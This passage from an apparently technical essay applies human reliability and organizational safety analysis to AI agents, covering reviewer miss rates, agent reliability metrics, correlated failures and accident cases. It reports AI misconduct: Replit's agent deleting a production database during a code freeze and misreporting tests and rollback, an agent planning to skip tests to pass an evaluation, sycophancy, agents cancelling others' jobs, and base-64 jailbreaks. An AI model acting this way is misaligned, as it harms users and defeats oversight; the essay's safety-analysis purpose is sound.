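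Participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects, or 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they caught one, so a manager could not have used it to decide which work to check again. Time spent was a much better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. After seeing their results halfway through, participants improved from catching 28% of the defects to 51%.

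People checking an agent that operates a web browser had similar trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants could watch the agent, correct its plan and try again, but 10 of 12 completed attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium ended with a wrong answer. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, when the cart held only two. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were no more accurate overall, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

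Professionals miss planted mistakes too. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some containing errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

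Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of doctors who had already had training in AI. It compared doctors who received some wrong recommendations from a language model with a control group who received only correct ones. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the control group's diagnostic accuracy was 84.9%, and flawed advice reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points.

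Expertise in the task itself offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. That error rate is high for a real product, so the figures show how strongly people can defer to AI but not how often radiologists misread scans at work.

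Effort and incentives also affect how people use AI advice. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures for companies' emissions that were labelled as AI suggestions, but that the researchers had written by hand with four types of planted error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of participants at 2,784. People corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice became surer of themselves and less accurate, but paying them for correct answers partly reversed this. Both results fit the local-rationality view quite well, since people took more care when it took less work or earned them more money.

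The evidence that people defer to machines is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on their own kind of work, while many of the others used paid online workers who judged unfamiliar cases and had no stake in them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with the general public, had people identify something themselves before they saw the AI's answer. They switched to a wrong AI answer in only 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Committing to an answer first may be a useful safeguard, though the experiment did not test that.

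Human review can also be very useful even when it is imperfect. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. It adds that omissions are harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

The miss rates above therefore can't be applied directly to a particular workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks. Asking people whether they check AI output is no substitute for such studies. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they check it. The programmers who missed silent defects could have truthfully said the same,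 because many of them ran checks, but not ones that would have exposed the defect.

### Whether the old factors fit

The coding experiment can be used to test SPAR-H. Participants moved on when they were satisfied with their solution, so time was not obviously short. An analyst who rated the tasks moderately complex and everything else ordinary would predict that people miss 2% of defects (0.01 × 2), but participants missed 61%. SPAR-H's formula needs a combined multiplier of about 150 to get from 0.01 to 0.61.

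This comparison is somewhat unfair to SPAR-H, because its nominal value describes trained operators and the experimenters chose defects that were hard to see. An analyst could also argue that the participants had no procedure for checking the agent's work. The multiplier for a missing procedure is 50, which alone raises the prediction to 50%. But if an analyst can defend a prediction of either 2% or 50%, the method gives little help in predicting how well a new kind of reviewer will do.

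Some of the eight factors match what the experiments found. Experience and training matter: beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an analyst should rate skill in the task rather than familiarity with the tool. Complexity also matters, because some defects were far easier to catch than others. Available time is the nearest equivalent to Ko's "cognitive overrun", in which output arrives too fast to verify. In SPAR-H, however, the situation determines how much time is available, whereas these participants largely decided for themselves how long to spend, and many stopped early because the work looked finished.

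SPAR-H has no factor for how well the AI has performed recently or for how obvious a fault is. Both seem to matter considerably. When a silent defect came immediately after an obvious one, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came between them, participants caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that vigilance can fade after one correct task. An analyst who rates the reviewer's conditions only at the start of a shift would miss this. It would be better to measure miss rates directly, by occasionally planting known faults in the agent's real output, and to use the performance shaping factors mainly as a list of things to change.

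### Simulated control rooms

Crews can also fail together, when junior members keep quiet or everyone accepts the same wrong explanation. Xiao, Tong and colleagues argue in *TEAM-SimHRA* (May 2026) that THERP, SPAR-H and IDHEAS cannot represent this, because analysts using them assign an error probability to an individual operator's task. They propose having language models act out the crew instead. Three AI agents play a supervisor, a coordinator and an operator, each with a prompt that sets out the character's knowledge, duties, rank and habits under stress. In each round, the agents receive an update on the plant, which follows the timeline of a real accident, and speak in order of rank. Another model then scores the transcript on measures such as how long the crew took to find the right diagnosis and how much it suppressed dissent.

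The researchers compared these scores with the historical record of two accidents, Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. A run passed if it met every criterion drawn from that record. Of the runs with usable scores, 10 of 23 passed for Three Mile Island and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl. In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the simulated crew took 134.8 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident. Every run that failed did so on the same measure, the share of incorrect procedural decisions. The researchers attribute that measure's large swings to unreliable scoring.

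The match with history is much less impressive than it looks, because a hidden moderator was active in every run. Whenever an agent departed from the record, for example by finding the correct diagnosis too early or challenging a superior, the moderator privately told it to change course. The moderator therefore partly caused the long delay and the suppressed dissent. The models' training data also very probably included accounts of both accidents.

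In pilot runs without the moderator, the agents tended to recover sooner than the real crews and to defer less to authority, which makes them doubtful substitutes for frightened operators on a night shift. This is also a serious obstacle to using the method for prediction, because a moderator has no record to enforce for an accident that has not happened yet.

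## How the AI agent is modelled

Language models are doubtful stand-ins for a human crew, so a description of human operators is unlikely to describe an AI agent well. To include an agent in a safety analysis, the analyst needs a *behaviour profile*, which describes how the agent's performance varies, what makes it vary, and what its failures look like to whoever receives its work. Engineers already have one kind of profile for equipment and another for people, but each fits an AI agent only in part.

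### The profiles for equipment and for people

The equipment profile is a failure rate. In the simplest case, the rate λ is constant, and a device has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for a time t without failing. A pump that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has about a 90% chance of running for 100 hours without failing. Engineers can measure λ on one batch of pumps and apply it to the next because the design stays the same.

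Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep most of the methods built on such rates but reinterpret the terms. Exposure may mean tool calls instead of hours, and a repair may mean retraining the model. They warn that old evidence no longer applies once the model, its tools or the documents it searches change. A steady rate can fit badly even for physical machines. When they analysed how often driverless test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode, the monthly counts for Waymo and Pony AI varied two to three times as much as their statistical model predicted. After they allowed for this extra variation, Waymo's apparent improvement was indistinguishable from chance.

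The human profile is the error probability used in human reliability analysis, adjusted for conditions such as fatigue. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI counterpart for each of the "dirty dozen", a well-known list of twelve causes of human error. Some of these counterparts work well. For example, an agent lacks knowledge if nobody gives it the right reference documents, and it lacks resources if it can't reach the software it needs.

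Fatigue fits AI agents less well. Bellay and colleagues use the term for an agent that needs more context than it can process, which can make it lose track of earlier instructions. A tired operator gets worse over a shift and needs sleep, but an overloaded agent may recover as soon as a new session starts. An analyst who rated the agent's "fitness for duty" would therefore track its working hours instead of the more relevant session length.

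Practitioners have also tried to extend the human methods. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a consultancy's blog post, does this for SHERPA, a 1986 technique for predicting human errors one task step at a time. The analyst writes down whether a person or an AI system performs each step, then looks for ways each step could fail. One example of an AI failure is a system that searched incident reports for patterns and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents, most of which merely mentioned equipment with glass parts. However, the new performance factors in the post, such as how transparent the AI is and how rarely it needs human action, nearly all describe what makes the *person's* job harder. The AI itself gets a list of failure modes and little about when they occur. (Hollnagel's FRAM has a similar gap, since it assumes that technology varies little.)

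### Repetition, wording and confidence

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a profile written for agents. It evaluates 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One set requires web browsing and file handling, and the other simulates a customer service desk where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

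Consistency was measured by running every task five times. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² for that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten at every task scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the rest has the same success rate but scores 1. This second agent is also much easier to make safe, because the organization can find the tasks it fails at and give them to someone else. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

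The researchers also reworded the instructions, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Most models still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but some did considerably worse after a rewording that a human clerk would barely notice. Bellay and colleagues describe large changes in output after small changes in input as a worst case for safety engineers. If a system behaves this way, good results on two similar inputs are weak evidence that it will handle a third correctly.

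Finally, each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task. *Calibration* compares that confidence with how often the agent is right, and *discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer who can't check every output can't use its confidence to choose which ones to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the others, where some of the newest models did worse.

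### Wrong measures and sudden changes

Most of these metrics start from a record of which tasks the agent passed, so an agent that cheats can look reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning included a plan to get through an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. Ko lists "optimizing the wrong signal" among the AI failure signatures for the same reason. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. A profile therefore needs a separate entry for what the agent does when passing the check is easier than doing the job. Testers can observe this by giving the agent tasks that it could pass by cheating.

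An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which became excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial but were harmful in combination. Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. In May 2025 somebody modified the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

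A vendor's update can change every copy of an AI agent at once, whereas when a hospital replaces a pharmacist, the managers know about it and the other pharmacists work as before. Pan and colleagues recommend that the organization document every change of model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. A behaviour profile should therefore name the exact configuration it describes and expire when that configuration changes.

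### Identical copies that fail together

Individual differences are a nuisance for human reliability analysts, who have to average over them, but they also offer some protection. A second pharmacist can catch errors the first one misses, because two pharmacists seldom have exactly the same blind spots. A second copy of an AI model offers less of this protection because it usually has the same blind spots as the first.

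*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment with pairs of agents that ran on the same model. One agent failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. In 90% of the missions where at least one agent failed, both did. The correlation persisted when neither agent saw the other's work, so one agent passing its mistakes to the other does not fully explain it. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the correlation but did not remove it.

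Reliability engineers' standard measure for this is the *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failure rate that is due to shared causes that disable the whole group. Typical values for well-designed redundant equipment are 1% to 10%, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). For AI reviewers, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives a beta of about 46% from a study of nine AI judges from seven model families.

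Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same fault 1% of the time. With a beta of 5%, this rises to about 1.4%. With a beta of 46%, it rises to about 4.9%, of which shared causes account for 4.6 percentage points. In that case the second checker catches about half of the faults the first one misses, while an analyst who assumed independence would have expected it to catch 90% of them.

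Adding more copies soon stops helping. If the errors of n agents have an average correlation ρ, the group is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 forecasters. At that correlation, even a thousand copies would be worth less than 1.5. A majority vote can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agents. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that the rule or program that combines the answers is a single point of failure, so extra agents can't reduce the failure rate below its own. And in simulations in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a fault in a shared source, such as a wrong observation or a broken tool, made two-out-of-three votes fail in 82% to 99.6% of unsafe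 cases. Without the shared fault, they failed in 1.3% or fewer.

Buying models from different companies may help less than one would hope. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions against reading too much into such figures, because any two models will tend to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, even if neither influences the other. A correlation measured on one set of tasks may therefore not hold on another. Shared failures still matter to a safety analyst, whatever their cause, because a second checker is of little use if it fails on the same hard cases as the first.

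### What an investigator needs to know

A profile describes what an agent tends to do, but an accident investigator has to explain what it did on one occasion. For such investigations, Ezell and colleagues adapted human factors methods such as HFACS and sorted causes into three groups.

*System factors* are the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools. *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could reach. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent did, and they come in four kinds. For example, an agent that is adding card payments to a website might

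- overlook payment code that already exists (observation)
- fail to realize that subscribers need repeat billing (understanding)
- build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making)
- leave out the error handling (action execution).

The four kinds are close to the functions in the NRC's IDHEAS method for human operators.

To identify system factors, investigators need documentation, change logs and the scaffolding's logs. For contextual factors, they need the user's prompts, the material the agent read and the state of its tools. Cognitive errors show up mainly in the model's reasoning, responses and actions. Public incident databases rarely contain any of this, and the records may not last. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing.

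### The deletion at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes. It also reportedly fabricated test results and data. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

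Ezell and colleagues' framework predates most analysis of the incident and does not cover it, but an investigator could apply it as follows.

| Group | What the public accounts suggest | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Replit's software did not enforce the freeze or keep development work away from live data | Scaffolding code and logs; system prompt; change logs |
| Contextual factors | The agent had a tool that could delete live data, and only Lemkin's instructions stood in the way | Lemkin's exact prompts; the agent's permissions; the state of the database before and after |
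| Cognitive errors | The agent took a destructive action despite the freeze (observation or decision-making) and was wrong about the rollback (understanding) | The full record of what the model received, wrote and did |

The first two rows are fairly certain because Replit's remedies match them. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The third row is much less certain, because the instruction may have dropped out of the agent's working context, or it may still have been there and the agent acted anyway.

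Other companies' agents have since done similar damage. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how the firm PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Its founder blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, while many people online blamed the founder. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Nobody can intervene that quickly, so an agent's permissions have to be set correctly before it starts work.

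### Can an AI agent make a cognitive error?

When Lemkin asked what had happened, Replit's agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This reply isn't evidence of panic, because a model trained on human writing will readily produce the kind of explanation a person gives after a blunder. An investigator whose form already includes "cognitive error" may still be tempted to record it.

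Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in output or behaviour and say that the term does not imply a human-like mind. They defend the term as a source of hypotheses. For example, some models comply with a malicious request in base-64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, although they would refuse the same request in plain English. Models may also fail in one language at a task they can do in another. An analyst who classes both as failures of understanding has a natural reason to look for other cases where a superficial change hides the meaning.

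One objection to the category is that it assumes a sequence. A person sees a gauge, works out what it means and chooses what to do, and psychologists have evidence for treating these as separate steps. Nobody has shown that a language model works in the same order. Its written reasoning isn't reliable evidence of this, because, as Ezell and colleagues themselves note, that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, add that language models have neither human experience nor the evolutionary history that shaped human thought, so ascribing human-like agency to them is problematic. One could also object that the category is unnecessary, because Replit's remedies would work whichever error the agent had made.

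The category is worth keeping as a label for where the visible behaviour went wrong, because that can affect the remedy. Repeating the freeze before every risky command would probably help if it had dropped out of the agent's context, but would do little if the agent had the instruction and overrode it. Investigators can also test such explanations on an AI agent. With the right model version and records, they could rerun the agent a hundred times with the freeze repeated and a hundred times without, whereas they couldn't rerun the *Herald*'s assistant boatswain's afternoon with one detail changed. A cognitive error in an incident report is only a hypothesis until someone runs such a test.

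The same caution applies to other practices borrowed from human safety. Bellay and colleagues contrast correcting the individual with changing the system around it, and they think AI developers have concentrated on the individual by retraining models. Among other system changes, they suggest giving data-heavy subtasks to separate agents so that the main agent's context stays short. Pan and colleagues would give an agent a written operating procedure as detailed as a junior operator's, but would restrict the agent's permissions as if it were untrusted software. Lemkin had told Replit's agent about the freeze, which was equivalent to giving it a procedure, but the agent's permissions were not restricted in this way.

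### One agent or a team

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, so the analyst has to decide how many performers there are. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so this would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, and the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

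Each team had a manager and eight coders who could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Ten consulting assignments also produced a clear gap for Opus 4.1, but mostly smaller ones for other models. Analysts therefore can't use a test of a single agent to predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

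The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average, and accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference by 84%, to 3.9 points. However, the AI model that identified the behaviours from transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements even though it had to quote evidence for them. The link between the behaviours and the gap was also weaker for the recommender.

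Agents reviewing one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program and who could change any file.

In these teams, all the agents worked towards the same result. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a limited resource. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and five models. The table shows results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message one another.

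| Shared resource | What counts as success | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

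In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group food orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The coordinator had an advantage because it received every request in one place, but missing information was only part of the problem. In the clinic scenarios where facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5's teams failed some urgent patients, and in 57% of those failures the agent handling the patient had all the facts by its last action. Agents also interfered with each other's work. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so judging them by total output would have rewarded it.

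A team of identical agents provides little more redundancy than a single agent, because the copies share their blind spots. Its members can also ignore problems that a single agent would have fixed, or undo each other's work, so it makes more sense to give the team its own profile, which testers measure in the arrangement that the organization will use. The analyst should still list members separately if they serve different people or have different permissions. Otherwise the model could not represent one user's agent cancelling another user's job.

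Xian and colleagues propose designing such arrangements with principles from the study of human organizations, provided they are "machine-compatible". The experiments suggest that this condition matters. Peer review is a standard safeguard among people, but it did little for the sepsis teams. A team lead improved results on the shared computing budget at every team size, but did almost nothing for group orders when Paliskara and colleagues gave it sole control of the checkout. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message that had already arrived. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them.

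Team size also matters. In the computing scenarios, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10% when the team grew from four agents to sixteen. A profile measured on a small team may therefore be badly wrong for a larger one, even if every agent is the same.

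## How the organization is modelled, and who answers for it

How an AI agent behaves depends partly on decisions made by people in the company other than its reviewer, such as how many agents work together, what they may delete and how long the reviewer gets for each change. It is often hard to say who made these decisions, because they pass through budgets, committees and several layers of management. Safety analysts have three main ways of representing such an organization, and a death at the Port of Auckland in New Zealand shows how they differ.

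Gault (2026) describes the accident in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, a High Court judgment on the port's former chief executive. Stevedores known as lashers fasten containers to a ship's deck and unfasten them for unloading. The port had a rule that nobody could be within three container widths (about 7.3 metres) of a working crane. In the early hours of 30 August 2020, a foreman who knew the rule let Pala'amo Kalati and another lasher work in bays next to the ones a crane was unloading. The crane operator could not see them. He lifted two containers, but one was still locked to a third underneath. The third came loose, fell on Kalati and killed him.

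### A source of weaknesses, a level under pressure, or an actor

Reason treated the organization as a source of latent conditions. An analyst using his model would start from the foreman's decision and look for weaknesses that already existed that night. For example, trainee assessment forms mentioned the three-container rule but the training manuals did not, and workers understood the rule differently. Reason compared such weaknesses to pathogens that a body can carry for years without falling ill. In his model, the organization plays no further part once managers have created the weakness. Reason accepted in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that every organization has latent conditions. Finding some after an accident therefore does not show that they caused it.

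Rasmussen's 1997 framework places the company in a hierarchy of six levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. Analysts draw these levels in a diagram called an AcciMap. Laws and policies should travel down the levels, and information about what is really happening should travel up. Rasmussen also described how managers try to keep the company from going bankrupt while workers try to keep their workload bearable. Both efforts tend to push the work towards the limit of safety, and people may not know where that limit is until they cross it.

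The port fits this picture only in part, because information certainly travelled up badly but commercial pressure explains less. A report to the board in March 2019 gave figures for incidents, near misses and rule-breaking, with a warning that the table was probably "not reflective of actual events" because people reported too little. Lashers on the night shift often broke the three-container rule, but Gault accepted that they did so because of social pressure within the crew, not because the company was pressing them to work faster.

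An analyst can also treat the organization itself as an actor. Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes a company as a coalition of groups with conflicting goals. The company rarely resolves these conflicts. It attends to one goal at a time and settles for an acceptable result on each. The port's board did something similar after a 2018 audit recommended better management of contractors, clearer responsibilities for senior managers and better safety reports. The board prioritized contractor management, and other improvements progressed slowly.

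In 2019 the port's manager of stevedoring proposed dividing the lashers into crews, each with a coach who could observe their work at any hour. Managers above him turned this down because the company was making only incremental changes. He then ran a smaller trial with the chief executive's support. It impressed the board, but the board wanted to introduce the new crews together with a major automation project. The company turned the proposal down again in mid-2020, a few weeks before Kalati died. The judgment does not record anyone deciding that the night shift should be poorly observed.

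Ko's "containing performer" is also an actor, but it is not equal to the human and the AI, because it also acts through them. In Ko's account, people set their own goals and can revise them, an AI system inherits its goal, and an organization writes a goal and passes it on to both through metrics, permissions and working conditions. Ko concludes that the direction of the whole work system depends only on the organization's goal.

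This works well for a headset like Burger King's Patty, where the company chooses whether the software monitors the worker or the work. It is too strong as a general claim. Ko cites Cyert and March in support of treating the organization as a performer, but their main point was that a company does not have a single goal. The port is also a counterexample. Its former chair testified that the chief executive always put safety before productivity, and Gault accepted that he had never limited spending on safety, but the lashers on the night shift still cut corners. An organization's goal may weaken or disappear before it reaches the workers, and analysts will miss this if they assume in their model that it arrives intact.

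### How organizations get used to danger

An organization's standards can also change without anybody deciding to change them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 with seven people aboard. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the original design allowed no damage to them from hot gas. From 1981 onward, engineers found damaged rings on some of the boosters they recovered. They analysed the damage, concluded that enough margin remained, and classed it as an acceptable risk. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each safe return seemed to confirm the previous decision.

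Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. She found that the engineers studied the warning signs carefully, and that they and their managers largely followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk. That is more disturbing than Ko's summary, in which people ignored the signs. A company can't prevent the normalization of deviance merely by telling people to take warnings seriously.

Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) puts more emphasis on scarce money and time. *Drift* is gradual movement towards danger through small adjustments that each seem reasonable. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 and killed all 88 people aboard. A large screw that moves part of the tail had worn out for lack of grease. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The airline extended the interval several times,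 and by 1996 it was eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours. No single extension looked reckless, and the regulator accepted them.

Both cases suggest comparing current practice with the original standard as well as with last year's practice. Suppose a company's reviewers used to read every change that a coding agent made, and now read one in ten. That is a large reduction, even if each step followed a quarter without incidents. But an analyst can't use either idea to identify dangerous changes in practice beforehand, and drift is much easier to recognize after a failure like the screw's. Companies relax rules all the time, and often rightly, because the original margin was wasteful.

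### Counting the same people twice

If an organization acts only through people, and those people are already in the model, an analyst who adds the organization may count the same cause twice. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of an agent's faults when the team has enough staff and 50% when it is short-staffed, and the company leaves the team short-staffed a quarter of the time. The overall miss rate in the company's records will then be 20% (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5). If the analyst enters 20% for the reviewer and then adds "understaffing" as a separate failure, they count understaffing twice. The analyst can avoid this by putting the company's staffing decision before the reviewer in the model, with a different miss rate for each level of staffing.

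This fixes the arithmetic, but the analyst still has to decide whether the staffing decision belongs to the company or to particular managers. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit accept that a group is nothing over and above its members and what they do, but argue that one often can't work out a group's decision on a question from its members' views on that question.

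Pettit gives the example of a company owned by its employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
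| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three employees oppose giving up the pay rise. But if they vote on each of the three reasons and let those votes determine the decision, the company buys the device. An analyst who had asked each employee about the pay rise would have predicted the opposite. List and Pettit also proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements if it treats all members alike, settles every question in the same way from their views on that question alone, and works for any consistent set of individual views.

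An organization should therefore have its own entry in a model when its procedures can produce a decision that differs from what its members would choose, and when that decision would probably stay the same if somebody else held the relevant job. The port's handling of the crew proposal seems to qualify, because the company did not carry out the proposal in time even though the chief executive and the board both liked it. The foreman's decision does not qualify, because it was one person's choice on one night, even though the company later accepted legal liability for it. A small firm whose owner decides everything does not need a separate entry either, since the owner is already in the model.

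### From management decisions to accident probabilities

Zahra Mohaghegh and Ali Mosleh published SoTeRiA (Socio-Technical Risk Analysis) in 2009 to bring organizations into PRA. Human reliability analysis already has performance shaping factors such as training. But Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues argue in *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors* that it treats the organizational factors too abstractly to show what causes them. An analyst can rate training as poor without modelling why. SoTeRiA adds these causes by working back from the accident. For airline maintenance, the steps would be roughly as follows.

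1. Draw the usual event trees and fault trees for an accident, such as one that begins with an engine failure.
2. Identify the tasks that affect the probabilities in those trees. Maintenance is one, because a badly maintained engine is more likely to fail.
3. Model the work process behind each task, such as inspecting a part, replacing it and signing off the job.
4. Model the performance of the people who do this work. Technicians with similar tasks count as one team, so the analyst does not need a model of each person.
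5. Connect their performance to the organization's safety culture, to its employees' shared perceptions of safety, and to practices such as training. Regulators and the business climate influence these in turn.

A change at the last step can then affect the first. For example, if the airline cuts training, technicians make more mistakes, engines fail more often and the calculated probability of an accident rises.

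Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh (2009) demonstrated the calculation for airline maintenance by combining several techniques. They represented the accident with fault trees and event sequences. For uncertain links, such as the effect of training on performance, they used a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes with a probability for each combination of them. For change over time, they used *system dynamics*, which simulates feedback and delay. A fixed error probability can't represent delay, which matters because a cut in training saves money immediately but may do little harm until the experienced technicians retire.

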